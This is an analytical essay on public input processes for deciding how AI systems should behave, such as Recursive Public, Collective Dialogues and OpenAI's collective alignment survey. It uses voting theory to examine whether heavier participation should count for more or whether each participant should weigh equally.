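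Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, and some of the people they reached had less influence than they should have had. One grantee, the Philippine news organisation Rappler, held over a dozen consultations in the autumn of 2023 and used OpenAI's Whisper software to transcribe the discussions led by human moderators. Rappler reports that some transcription errors significantly changed the meaning of what participants said in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Counts of attendance or votes would include these participants like any others, and would not show that the record may credit them with opinions they don't hold.

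Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. If so, the date of a consultation affects its result, and people who are able to come back later can correct an earlier answer. OpenAI suggests collecting input often enough to catch real changes, but in an open process, frequent rounds would also favour people with time to keep returning.

The Collective Dialogues team found that every session contained a small group who felt strongly that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions, and that majority voting produced rules this group strongly disagreed with. This is an ordinary lost vote if each person should count once, but it is a problem if the strength of an objection should count, because an agree-or-disagree vote doesn't record it. Another grantee, Inclusive.AI, experimented with voting tokens that people could spread over several statements to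 show how strongly they felt.

### An open invitation and a recruited sample

Two of the grantees found participants in nearly opposite ways. *Recursive Public* was a joint project of the British think tank Chatham House, the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, the volunteer community that had worked on the Uber consultation. vTaiwan announced its first discussion as an "open deliberation". *Collective Dialogues* recruited and paid a sample of Americans.

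#### Recursive Public

Who an open invitation reaches depends on who passes it on. In *Recursive Public*, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) report recruiting an international group of 528 people through a website, social media, direct emails and newsletters, including those of Effective Altruism London and an Aspen Institute leadership programme. They recruited a second group of 327 through a youth network at Chatham House, and a third of 212 through contacts and social media in Taiwan.

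The international group's members came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK. About half worked in or around AI, and around 65% were men. The team defends unrepresentative groups by appealing to a "voices in the room" approach, which aims to include every important interest. That argument suits the Uber consultation, where the organisers could list the affected parties and check that drivers, riders and officials had all taken part. It is less convincing for an international discussion of AI, because AI affects almost everyone and the participants were mostly people the organisers could reach through their networks.

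Devine and colleagues also conclude that a significant proportion of the general public wants to take part in governing AI. Their figures can't show this, because they include how many people accepted the invitation but not how many saw it and ignored it.

The three groups in the report add up to 1,067 people, and the team says it engaged with over 1,000, but the report puts the number who took part in the digital consultations at "700+". If both counts are right, roughly 300 members of the groups may never have voted. Participants could vote in Polis on as many or as few statements as they liked, and the report has no figures for votes per person.

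The international group's first discussion, on what AI governance should deal with, included 389 statements. For one analysis, the team kept the 250 that had more than five votes and on which over 75% of voters gave the same answer. A statement could therefore qualify with six votes, five of them the same, from a group of 528. The examples that the report presents as highly consensual each had between 46 and 87 agree and disagree votes combined, which is still at most about a sixth of the group.

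Combining votes by theme also caused problems. The youth group discussed whether AI should give different answers in different cultures, and the team had Anthropic's Claude summarise the results. The summary sorts the statements into three themes and gives each a number of agrees and disagrees. These numbers can't be vote totals, because the three themes have 203 disagrees between them, while a single statement, that ChatGPT should answer questions on women's rights differently by country, had 207. The summary also names universal principles as the theme with the most consensus. That theme had the most agrees, at 281, but they made up only 77% of its votes, compared with 93% for the theme about careful regulation. The team's human analysts described the participants as roughly evenly split on whether rules should be universal or local.

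Ranking themes by their number of agree votes can also favour the people who write the most statements. The universal-principles theme contained 25 statements and the regulation theme 12, so if the votes on each statement add to its theme's total, the first theme had about twice as many chances to gain agree votes.

#### Collective Dialogues

The recruited process left far less to the participants. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three runs of it, held to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. The team used Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, to recruit 1,500 or 1,600 people per run in proportion to the US census, and paid them $12 to $15 an hour.

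The discussions took place on Remesh, a platform that leads everyone through the same sequence. Participants learn about the issue, answer an open question, vote on other people's answers, and choose between pairs of answers. In a live session they do this simultaneously, in rounds of a few minutes each. About 90% of recruits finished. In Gelauff's Polis conversations, by contrast, a quarter of the participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session. Payment and a fixed programme seem to remove much of the variation in participation volume, though they can't change who signs up to Prolific.

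Each run produced nearly 100,000 votes, or a little over 60 per person on average. That covers only a small part of the possible combinations of people and answers. The software fills in the rest with *elicitation inference*, which estimates from a person's few votes how she would have voted on everything else. To find answers with support in every demographic group, Konya and colleagues scored each answer by the lowest level of agreement in any group. Because the groups were demographic, people couldn't change the groupings by voting more, as they can in Polis.

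The contributions turned into policy as follows:

1. In a first dialogue, 250 or 300 people gave their views.
2. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, drafted policy clauses from the answers with the widest support, and the organisers picked which clauses to keep.
3. Experts suggested changes, and the organisers revised the text.
4. Another 250 or 300 people commented on it in a second dialogue, and the organisers revised it again.
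5. A final sample of 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the whole policy.

In the last step, the 1,000 people in the final sample could only vote on the finished text, with one vote each. Much of the influence lay in the earlier steps. The experts came from the organisers' personal networks. Experts and participants in the second dialogue could both suggest changes, but the organisers decided which ones to make. The process has the same weakness as a Polis conversation in which a few authors write most of the statements, and counting each person's votes would not show it. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant organisers could damage the process.

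Support for the three policies ranged from 75% to 81% in the final samples and was at least 70% in every demographic group. Although vaccines are a divisive subject, the vaccine policy had at least 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. However, support rose each time the team asked again after participants had gone through the clauses one by one, so the figures depend partly on when people answered.

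The scoring method protects demographic groups but not people who share only an opinion, which also helps explain how a minority with strong views could lose every time. Suppose 8% of the population strongly opposes a clause, spread evenly over all ages, religions and parties. Every group then shows 92% support, so the lowest score is also 92%, and the clause looks like a near-perfect compromise.

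These projects don't show whether the two ways of recruiting lead to different conclusions about AI. Recursive Public found firm agreement, which it defined as 70% or more, on 307 of the 389 statements in its first discussion. The youth group reached it on only two of 51. Both groups were recruited through outreach, so recruitment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The first discussion was about broad priorities, while the youth group's was about a hard choice between universal and local rules. Collective Dialogues used different questions again. A fair test would put the same statements to an open group and a recruited sample at the same time.

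### Later processes

Recruited samples have remained common since the first experiments. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes a current series of the same name, run with Remesh and Prolific, in which people deliberate online for 15 to 60 minutes. The organisers use methods that favour agreement across groups to combine the answers, and say they also record minority concerns.

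The Collective Intelligence Project has published differing participation totals. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports more than 6,000 people over seven rounds, while *Democracy and AI*, its review of the year, reports over 10,000 participants in six dialogues. In a reply to a reader, the organization puts one round at 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Rounds of that size would fit the lower total much better.

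A round of 1,000 people averages about 14 participants per country. That may be enough for a rough picture of world opinion, but it gives very little information about any single country. The project describes its sample as representative of the globe, but the grant teams' experience is a reason for caution, because participants all have to be online and, if the earlier pattern holds, may be more optimistic about AI than their neighbours.

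OpenAI has also continued to gather public input, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how AI models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to act. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. OpenAI also mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. These studies may have been part of the same work.

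In this arrangement the public comments on rules that the company has already written. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI could at least show each other new ideas. A follow-up post by OpenAI describes a task in which people first ranked possible responses and then rated six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether the model should do something or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. People could add criteria, but nobody else saw or rated them. This prevents a few authors from steering everyone else's votes, as they can in Polis, but it also prevents a good idea from gathering support.

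A company can also survey its own users, which is cheap and can reach very large numbers of people. Those who avoid the product, perhaps because they object to it, then have no influence on the results. Among users, frequent ones are more likely to see the invitation. Suppose it appears at random in one session out of twenty. Someone who opens the product once a month has a 5% chance of seeing it that month, while someone who opens it twenty times has a 64% chance. Frequent users therefore carry more weight as a group, even if each person can answer only once.

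The Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports on a small Polis exercise at a conference in Oxford in 2026. The 61 participants cast 551 votes on 20 statements and formed three opinion groups. They averaged about nine votes each, so quite a few may have fallen below Polis's usual seven-vote threshold. The report gives 97% agreement that people should always be able to reach a real person when they use government services. Statements received an average of 28 votes, so that figure probably reflects the views of a few dozen people who had chosen to attend a conference on civic AI.

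The table separates the open process from the recruited ones. The last two rows, a company survey and a conference exercise, do not fit neatly under either heading.

| Entry | Process | Who took part | What each person could contribute | How the organisers combined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Recursive Public (2023) | 528 international, 327 youth and 212 Taiwanese participants, through networks and public invitations | Any number of votes and statements in Polis | Share of agreement on each statement, then themes drawn up by people and language models |
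| Recruited | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | 1,002 US adults matched on four traits and familiar with generative AI | About 38 votes on average (34 in the published accounts), and statements after 30 votes | Ranking by group-aware consensus, with duplicates merged |
| Recruited | Collective Dialogues (2023) | 1,500 to 1,600 paid US adults per run, balanced to the census | A guided session, with just over 60 votes on average | Estimated votes, lowest agreement in any demographic group, revisions after expert and public comments, and a final vote |
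| Recruited | Global Dialogues (2025) | About 1,000 people from around 70 countries in one round | A session of 15 to 60 minutes | Methods that favour agreement across groups |
| Company survey | OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | Over 1,000 people worldwide | Rankings and, in the follow-up post, ratings of six criteria plus any of their own | Comparison with the Model Spec |
| Conference | Civic AI Conference (2026) | 61 participants | About nine votes on average, on 20 statements | Polis, with three opinion groups |

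## The view that participation shows who cares and should count

Fixed sessions like those of Collective Dialogues remove most of the differences in how much people take part. Defenders of open processes can object that those differences are informative, since people tend to spend time on what matters to them. On this argument, which is much older than online voting, a convener who evens out participation may discard the best available evidence of who cares.

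### A mild majority against an intense minority

Suppose 60 people slightly prefer one option and 40 people strongly prefer the other. Under majority rule, the 60 win. Political scientists call this the *intensity problem*, and Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) is one of its best-known statements. In a passage that Kendall and Carey quote, Dahl says that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care about equally might still find it intolerable for a bare majority with a slight preference to defeat a bare minority with a very strong one. He adds that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

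In 1960, Henry Mayo conceded much the same. He asked whether it would offend common sense and fair play to let a lukewarm majority of just over half the voters overrule a passionate minority of just under half, and replied that "in such artificial terms the answer is yes". Kendall and Carey complain that neither writer gives a proper ethical reason. Mayo says only that the case would hardly ever arise, and Dahl relies on the value of stability.

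Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of old student notes whose host won't vouch for their accuracy. In the notes, he considers judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate, and finds that neither solves it. One difficulty is that a rule giving intense minorities more power has to identify them, and an ordinary ballot doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. Voluntary participation is attractive because it might let people reveal their intensity without anyone having to measure it.

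Kendall and Carey took intensity seriously, but they didn't think intense preferences should win just because they are intense. They describe politics as a process in which the people who want a change and the people who resist it plead their cases before a kind of jury of citizens who aren't involved in the dispute. This is close to the reverse of the participation view, because the people with the least at stake decide after listening to those with the most. In an open input process, many of these uninvolved citizens will never take part.

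### Power in proportion to stake

Kendall and Carey found no ethical premise for counting strength of feeling. Brighouse and Fleurbaey supply one for counting stakes. They derive their principle, that power should be proportional to stakes, partly from equal respect. If a whole nation votes on a matter that concerns one town, every citizen has the same power, but people with nothing to lose can outvote the townspeople. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that such a system shows everyone equal respect, but little respect. They also appeal to autonomy, since a person has more control over her life if she has more say in the decisions that affect her most, and complete say over those that affect only her, such as what to believe.

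Their remaining argument is about results. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if each voter's weight equals the difference the decision makes to her interests, and people vote according to their interests, the option with the larger total benefit wins between any two options. If the decision is worth 1 to each of the 60 people and 2 to each of the 40, for example, the smaller group wins 80 to 60. These weights also rule out the cycles that can occur under ordinary majority rule, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. A planner who thinks gains matter more when they go to the worst off can build that priority into the weights.

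We would still need a vote even if we knew everyone's stakes, because we can know how much a person has at stake without knowing which option she favours. In the Uber consultation, for instance, a convener could see that the rules would affect drivers' incomes without knowing which rules each driver wanted.

The philosophers Angell and Huseby defend weighting votes by a criterion based on personal autonomy, and argue that the rival criterion proposed by Brighouse and Fleurbaey faces serious objections.

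Even if we accept the principle, it doesn't justify every kind of extra influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey distinguish influence gained by giving good reasons, which other voters accept on reflection, from influence gained through charisma, manipulation, threats or the strength of an organised group. Writing a convincing statement in Polis arguably gives a participant influence of the acceptable kind. But a participant who turns the axes of the map by casting two hundred votes hasn't persuaded anybody, so her influence needs another defence, presumably that she has more at stake.

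Abstention might provide that defence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider a 40% minority with high stakes and a 60% majority with low stakes. If the whole minority votes and just over a third of the majority abstains, the minority wins, as it would if votes were weighted in proportion to stakes. But they warn that non-participation sometimes leaves important interests under-represented, and they want to judge each case by whether the right interests were represented.

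### Staying away as a choice

The political theorist Ben Saunders goes further in defending unequal turnout. In *Increasing turnout*, Saunders (2010) opposes compulsory voting, arguing that lower turnout may leave a decision to the people it affects most, even when turnout differs between social groups. Getting more people to vote could then distort the outcome. In *The democratic turnout ‘problem’*, Saunders (2011) argues that democracy requires only that citizens have the opportunity to exercise power, and that the right to vote can be valuable to someone who never uses it.

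A critic, Clara Fischer, pointed out how hard it is to work out whom a decision affects, and by how much. Saunders agrees, and uses the point to support his own view that, because the state can't make that judgment well, it should give everyone a vote and let each person decide whether her interests are at stake. An open input process works in much the same way. A convener can invite taxi drivers but can't know which passengers rely on a taxi to get home from a night shift, whereas each passenger knows whether she does.

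Saunders, however, moves between two ideas. He says that higher turnout in a group may show that its members feel more strongly, and also that people should vote if they think their interests are at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept only interests as a reason to give someone more power. Strength of feeling matches interests if people judge their own interests correctly, but someone who doesn't realise that a rule about medical advice from chatbots will affect her has a stake in it and sees no reason to take part.

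Saunders accepts that unequal turnout can be harmful where it makes existing disadvantage worse, but he says the fault then lies in the disadvantage, not in the failure to vote. This distinction is useful in debates about compulsory voting but less useful to a convener interpreting results. If long working hours kept people away, their views are missing from the results regardless of where the fault lies.

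The argument is also stronger for elections than for input processes. Kevin Elliott claims that citizens have a duty to vote because representatives will neglect those who don't. Saunders (2025), in *Voting, Representation, and Institutions*, replies that politicians can't be sure who will stay at home next time. A neglected group might turn out at the next election, or a rival might mobilise it, so politicians have some reason to look after its interests now. People who ignored an invitation to a Polis conversation pose no comparable threat, because they can't vote the convener out.

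Saunders repeats in the same article that universal turnout can help a fairly indifferent majority defeat a minority with more at stake. He thinks unequal turnout may roughly match people's stakes, though he concedes that the match is unlikely to be perfect. He also mentions New Zealand's separate constituencies for Māori voters, which can guarantee a group seats in proportion to its size even if fewer of its members vote. A convener could borrow this idea by fixing each group's share of the result in advance. How strongly people cared would still affect who had the most say within a group, but a group with low turnout would keep its share.

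### How costs turn intensity into votes

Economists have a more exact version of the argument, which treats the best outcome as the one with the greatest total benefit. A person votes if the benefit she expects from voting is greater than the cost to her. Write *v* for the intensity of her preference, *p* for the chance that her vote changes the result, and *c* for her cost. She votes if

*c* < *p* × *v*

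The earlier example had 60 people with intensity 1 and 40 with intensity 2. If *p* × *v* is worth one minute to each of the 60 and two minutes to each of the 40, and the time needed to vote is spread evenly from zero to ten minutes in both groups, then a tenth of the mild group can vote in less than one minute, so six of them vote. A fifth of the intense group can vote in less than two minutes, so eight of them vote. The 6 to 8 ratio of votes equals the ratio of total benefits, 60 to 80. If everyone had to vote, the mild side would win 60 to 40.

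Each person in this example only has to decide whether voting is worth the trouble, not report how much she cares. This is the argument's main appeal when applied to input processes, because people can exaggerate their feelings in a survey without any extra effort but have to spend time to vote.

The result depends heavily on how much time voting takes, though. If the benefits stay the same but voting takes between one and eleven minutes, depending on the person, nobody on the mild side votes and four people on the intense side do. If it takes between zero and one minute, practically everyone votes, and the mild majority wins 60 to 40 again. Turnout therefore exaggerates differences in intensity when participating takes too much effort, and conceals them when it takes very little. Pressing "agree" on a card takes a few seconds, which is probably too little to separate people who care a lot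 from people who care slightly once they have opened the page. Finding the conversation and deciding to join it may separate them better.

### What Krishna and Morgan prove

So far the chance of changing the result has been the same for both sides, but in a real vote it depends on what everybody else does. Krishna and Morgan (2015), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, take this into account and allow intensities, voting costs and the size of the electorate to vary at random. They identify conditions under which a large majority-rule election picks the option with the greater total benefit with probability one, and show that it can pick the other option if these conditions fail.

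The steps are easier to follow in a preliminary version, Krishna and Morgan (2012). Its model has two candidates. Each citizen supports one of them with an intensity between 0 and 1, and has a cost of voting. Costs have the same distribution among both candidates' supporters, are independent of intensity, and can be arbitrarily close to zero. Citizens know their own preference and cost, but only the distribution of other people's. Their only reason to vote is to influence who wins.

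Call the mild side 1 and the intense side 2. Write *s* for the number of supporters on a side, *v* for their average intensity, and *p* for the chance that one more vote for that side changes the result. If costs are spread evenly from zero, the expected votes satisfy

votes₁ / votes₂ = (*s*₁*v*₁ / *s*₂*v*₂) × (*p*₁ / *p*₂)

In the example, the first factor is 60/80. The second is above 1, so the ratio of votes falls between 60/80 and an even split. A single vote matters only if it breaks a tie or creates one. The side that is behind is more often exactly one vote short than the side that is ahead, so its supporters have slightly more reason to turn out. Krishna and Morgan call this a kind of "underdog effect".

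The effect narrows the gap but can't reverse it. Suppose the mild side were expected to get more votes. The intense side would then be the underdog, so its votes would be more likely to matter. It also has the larger total benefit, so both factors in the equation would favour it and it would be expected to get more votes, which contradicts the assumption. The intense side must therefore be ahead.

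In a large electorate, voting costs do not need to be evenly spread for the argument to hold. As the number of citizens grows, each citizen's chance of changing the result falls towards zero, so only people with very low costs still vote. Almost any smooth distribution of costs is close to even over a tiny range just above zero, so the same reasoning applies. The share of citizens who vote shrinks towards zero, but the number of voters keeps growing, so luck has less and less effect on the result. A tenth of the population can beat the other nine tenths if its members care more than nine times as much.

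This guarantees the right winner but not an accurate margin. With Krishna and Morgan's approximation for large electorates, the example gives about 66 votes to 80. If citizens are also uncertain how many people are on each side, the ratio of votes approaches the square root of the ratio of benefits, which gives about 69 to 80. The mild side then has 46% of the votes but only 43% of the total benefit. The difference is small here but grows as the sides become more unequal. If the intense side had nine times the mild side's total benefit, it would get only three times the votes under the square-root rule. Input processes usually report rates of agreement rather than a winner, so they rely on the margin, whose accuracy the theorem doesn't guarantee.

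The theorem is also limited to simple majorities. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs twice as many votes for it as against it, and Krishna and Morgan show that its opponents' benefits then count four times as much as its supporters', the square of the required ratio. The rule favours opponents directly and also gives them more reason to vote, because near the threshold one vote against the proposal is more likely to change the outcome than one vote for it. Recursive Public defined firm agreement as 70% or more. If the same mathematics applied there, which is far from certain, opponents would count about 5.4 times as much as supporters.

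### Costly action as a signal

In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), the political scientist Seth Hill gives a version of the argument in which no single vote has to change the result. Hill argues that politicians want to win elections but can't directly observe how strongly voters feel about an issue. People who feel strongly spend time or money on political action, for instance by volunteering or donating. Politicians take this as a sign of strong feeling and may side with the smaller group.

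Suppose one in twenty of the 60 people on the mild side would switch candidates over the issue, as would one in five of the 40 on the intense side. A candidate who sides with the 40 gains eight votes and loses three. Following the signal is therefore in her interest, whether or not she believes that intense minorities deserve to win.

Conveners also look at who took part and how much, so signalling describes an input process better than tie-breaking does. But signalling works only if taking part demands enough time or effort to put off people who care little, so giving up an evening for a discussion is a fairly good signal and a single click is a poor one. Taking part also has to be about equally demanding for everyone, and it may be harder for people with small children or slow internet connections. The convener also has to be able to see how much effort people made, and a published agreement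 rate of 70% doesn't show whether they gave up an evening or just clicked.

Kendall and Carey raise a more general doubt about inferring preferences from actions. They imagine a man who would like to take his pay and disappear but goes home to his family out of duty. They object to theorists who insist that he must therefore "prefer" to go home. Similarly, someone may complete a consultation because a teacher or an employer asked her to, and the convener would learn little from her hundred votes about how much she cares.

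A convener also has less reason than a politician to interpret participation carefully. A candidate who mistakes a noisy group for one that cares intensely may lose votes at the next election, while a company that makes the same mistake when deciding how its chatbot should behave may never find out.

### When participation selects the wrong people

The theory that people participate only when it is worth their time and effort supports this view, but it also gives a reason to doubt it. In *Large Electorates and Decisive Minorities* (1999), Colin Campbell shows that a minority can decide a large election when voting takes time and effort. This result supports the view if the minority has more at stake, but its members may just find it easier to vote.

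Suppose that 100 people care equally about a decision, and that voting is worth one minute of trouble to each of them. For ninety of them, the trouble of voting is spread evenly between zero and ten minutes. The other ten have plenty of free time, so for them it is only between zero and one minute. All ten vote, along with nine of the ninety, so the group of ten wins by 10 votes to 9, although the others have nine times as much at stake in total. Participation depends on how much people benefit from voting relative to the trouble it takes. A convener who sees only that the ten took part can't tell whether they felt strongly or had time to spare. An organised campaign can produce the same pattern by sending its supporters a direct link and telling them what to press.

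Participation can also favour people with extreme positions. In *Meetings with Costly Participation* (2000), Martin Osborne, Jeffrey Rosenthal and Matthew Turner study a meeting that is open to everyone but burdensome to attend, and whose outcome is a compromise between those present. They find that few people attend and that those who do have extreme positions.

Suppose a meeting settles on the average position of those present. Nine people have come, and their average is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A tenth person at 60 would move the average by one point, while someone at 100 would move it by five. If people come only when they can move the outcome by at least three points, everyone between 20 and 80 stays at home.

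Those moderates may care a great deal about the issue. A person at 50 might be appalled by an outcome of 100 but still stay at home, because she expects the people at the two ends to balance each other and is fairly content with the likely compromise. Staying at home is riskier if the meeting instead takes the position of its middle member. With four people at 10 and five at 90, the outcome is 90, but if one of the five switched to 10, the outcome would be 10.

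Krishna and Morgan avoid this problem because their elections have only two candidates, so there is no middle position. In Polis, a moderate can disagree with extreme statements from both sides, a way of taking part that a meeting doesn't offer. The meeting model probably fits writing statements better than voting on them, because someone who finds the existing statements acceptable has little reason to add another, while someone who thinks they all miss the point has a strong reason to.

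### Taking part when nothing is binding

In Krishna and Morgan's model, a person who has no chance of changing the result never votes, however much she cares. By that logic, most public input processes on AI would attract nobody, because they don't hold binding votes. OpenAI, for example, said in advance that the results of its grant programme wouldn't bind it. But people do join these processes, so they must expect something from them other than a decisive vote.

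Participants may expect to have a little influence. In that case, *m*, the small amount by which a person thinks her vote moves the convener, replaces the chance of changing the result. If *m* is the same for everyone, the benefit of voting is again proportional to intensity. There is also no underdog effect, because a vote doesn't have to make or break a tie to matter. In the example, turnout returns to exactly 60 to 80. So the lack of a binding vote doesn't defeat the argument, and in this respect a consultation could reflect intensity better than an election does.

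But people probably differ in how much influence they think they have. If the 40 people on the intense side think their votes move the convener half as much as the other side thinks its votes do, this cancels out their greater intensity, and the votes split 60 to 40 against them. Groups that earlier consultations ignored may well believe their votes count for less, and with good reason. They would then lose influence because they had little before.

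People may also take part because they enjoy it. Someone then votes if

*c* < *m* × *v* + *e*

where *e* is the enjoyment. Suppose again that costs are spread evenly from zero to ten minutes, and that influence is worth one minute to each person on the mild side and two to each on the intense side. If everyone also gets one minute's worth of enjoyment, 20% of the mild side and 30% of the intense side vote, which makes 12 votes each. At three minutes' worth, the mild side wins by 24 to 20. If only the mild side enjoys voting, it wins by 24 to 8.

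Conveners often try to make participation pleasant because more people then join and fewer leave early. On the participation view, the drawback is that as enjoyment grows relative to the value of influence, turnout becomes a weaker measure of how strongly people care. The result moves back towards a simple headcount if people enjoy the process equally, and towards the views of those who enjoy it most if they don't.

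Another difficulty is that participants in an input process can cast many votes each, while Krishna and Morgan's citizens cast at most one. Suppose that someone who cares twice as much is twice as likely to join and, once she has joined, casts twice as many votes. Her expected weight in a pooled tally, *wᵢ = qᵢ × nᵢ*, is then four times as large. The 60 mild participants and the 40 intense ones would have total weights in the ratio 60 to 160, giving the intense side twice the relative weight that its total benefit warrants. Averaging by person would bring the ratio back to 60 to 80. Even someone who wants intensity to count therefore has a reason to weight all participants equally once they have joined, because intensity already affects who joins.

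In Polis, the extra votes also often go to questions in which the voter has little stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose weights specific to each pair of options, because a person may have a great deal at stake in one choice and almost nothing in another. Polis participants can't choose their next card, so someone who cares only about how a chatbot talks to children may have to vote on fifty statements before seeing one about that. She then influences fifty results she doesn't care about, and her vote on the one that matters to her counts the same as the vote of someone indifferent to it.

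## The view that each person should weigh the same however much they take part

Most defenders of equal weight think that a convener who asks for the public's views owes each member of the public the same say, and that putting in more effort doesn't entitle anyone to a larger one. A weaker reason for equal weight is practical. A convener who can't tell whether someone takes part a lot because of strong feeling or because of free time might count everyone equally because no better weights are available.

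### What a convener owes to people who do little

Verba (2003), in *Would the Dream of Political Equality Turn out to Be a Nightmare?*, collects several reasons for giving citizens an equal voice. An equal voice marks each citizen as a full member of the community. People who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if nobody had a bigger say than they did. Governments also tend to look after the needs they hear about, so they may neglect people they don't hear from.

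Membership and acceptance matter less when a process only advises a company, since taking part doesn't make anyone a citizen and nobody has to obey the result. But neglect is as much a risk in a consultation as in an election. Accuracy is a simpler reason for conveners to weight people equally. They usually report results as shares of people, and "half the participants support side A" is false if side A's half of the votes came from a tenth of the participants.

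Putting a link on a website gives everyone the right to take part, but Verba points out that using a right takes time, money and skill, and that it helps to be asked. Richer and better-educated citizens tend to have the advantage in all of these. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, similarly complain that town halls and public hearings favour confident speakers with time to spare over shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. In *Unequal Participation*, his 1996 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Lijphart argued that low turnout in elections works against poorer citizens, and that unequal turnout means unequal influence.

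Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady distinguish people who can't take part from people who choose not to. A woman who misses a meeting because she can't afford a babysitter loses a say she wanted, while a man who stays home to watch television does not. On people who choose not to take part, Verba comes close to Saunders, who thinks democracy owes people only the opportunity. But an open process records neither the woman nor the man, so the convener can't tell which absences to worry about.

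Some of the people who can't take part may have a lot at stake. In the American survey that Verba uses, people on means-tested benefits were about half as common among community activists as in the population, although few citizens depend more on what the government does.

The gap also changes which subjects officials hear about. In the same survey, 64% of advantaged people (some college and a family income of at least $50,000) had sent officials at least one explicit message in a year, compared with 23% of disadvantaged people (no college and at most $20,000). Among those who had, 11% of the advantaged and 24% of the disadvantaged raised basic needs such as food or housing, while 18% of the advantaged and 6% of the disadvantaged raised taxes or government spending. With 100 people in each group, officials would hear from about 13 people on each subject. If everyone had sent a message, and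 the silent people in each group had the same concerns as the others, officials would hear from 35 people on basic needs and 24 on taxes and spending.

Unequal participation doesn't always distort opinion this much. Verba and his colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that American voters and non-voters answered policy questions similarly. In that case, how much people take part is barely related to what they think, so weighting everyone equally would change little. Participants and non-participants differed more for activities that take more effort than voting, and they differed more in their needs than in their answers to policy questions.

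Verba also takes seriously the worry that more equal participation would be less informed. College graduates in the survey got an average of 5.7 items right on a test of political knowledge, while people with no college got 3.7. The graduates were also more tolerant of unpopular speech. He concludes that this drawback matters less than the harm from unequal voice, partly because educated people may use their knowledge to pursue policies that benefit themselves. His reply seems stronger for questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in politics, than for questions of fact, such as which medical advice is dangerous.

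### Random invitations

To give people equal weight, a convener has to even out both their chances of joining and how much they participate afterwards. Drawing names at random evens out their chances of being invited.

Fishkin (2006), in *Strategies of Public Consultation*, sees two weaknesses in open consultations. People who don't feel strongly, or don't belong to an organised group, tend not to take part, so participants are unrepresentative. A group that mobilises enough supporters can also take over the process and speak in the public's name. In his example, *Time* magazine asked the world to choose the century's greatest thinker, statesman, entertainer and captain of industry, among others. Turkish voters organised, and Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, came first in every category, millions of votes ahead.

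On the participation view, one merit of open processes is that people with strong feelings take part more. Capture is harder to defend, because although the Turkish voters may well have cared a great deal, their votes did not help identify the century's greatest entertainer.

A random sample can also include too few people from a small group with relevant knowledge. In a city with a million adults, 3,000 of whom drive taxis, a random sample of 1,000 people will include about three drivers, and there is a 5% chance that it includes none. Three is the right number for a tally in which everyone counts equally, but it may be far too few for writing statements, because the drivers know things about the trade that other people wouldn't think of. A convener could invite another hundred drivers to write and vote, and then scale the drivers' votes down to their 0.3% share of the city. The drivers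 would then have more influence over what people discuss without having more weight in the result.

Small samples raise the same difficulty for every group. Fishkin notes that citizens' juries, which typically bring together 12 or 18 people for several days or longer, are too small for anyone to show that they are representative.

### Floors and ceilings

Once people have joined, a convener can limit the differences in how much they do. For politics in general, Verba considers a floor, which would require everyone to take part to some degree, and a ceiling, which would stop anyone from doing more than a certain amount. Elections already have a ceiling of one vote each. Verba thinks a full programme of both would be very hard to carry out and would restrict freedom, since it might compel people to attend meetings or forbid them to write more letters. An input process can impose both more easily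 because people who dislike the terms can leave.

When people leave before completing a fixed workload, differences in how much they do become differences in who takes part. If a convener counts only people who cast exactly 30 votes, everyone counted has the same volume, but someone who would have left after six votes counts for nothing. Many Polis participants stop before 30 votes, so a fixed workload is more realistic with paid participants, as in Collective Dialogues.

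Setting a maximum on each person's participation, but no minimum, keeps the people who do little. Enríquez and colleagues warn that unlimited commenting lets a few people dominate a discussion, and they describe deliberation platforms that limit how often each person can comment. A cap on votes would have a similar effect. In the earlier 100-person example, ten people cast 90 votes each for side A and ninety people cast ten each for side B. A cap of 30 votes per person would lower side A's share of the pooled tally from 50% to 25% and discard 600 of the 1,800 votes. A cap of ten would lower it to 10%, which is side A's true share of the participants, and discard 800 votes.

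The cap removes the distortion completely only if it is set at the level of the least active person. In Gelauff's conversations, where a tenth of the participants cast at most one vote, that would discard nearly all the data. A moderate cap is still useful because it limits how much the few most active people can distort the result.

Caps on statements stop one person from flooding the list, but they do little about the influence of a single successful statement.

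### Counting people after the votes are in

Weighting the votes afterwards avoids discarding any. In the 100-person example, the per-person mean counts each vote from a heavy voter as 1/90 and each vote from a light voter as 1/10, which returns the result to 10% for side A and 90% for side B.

The drawback is that averages based on few votes are unreliable. Someone who would agree with 60% of all the statements will show either 0% or 100% agreement after one vote, and her average counts as much as one based on ninety votes. With many such people the errors largely cancel out, but in a small process they may not.

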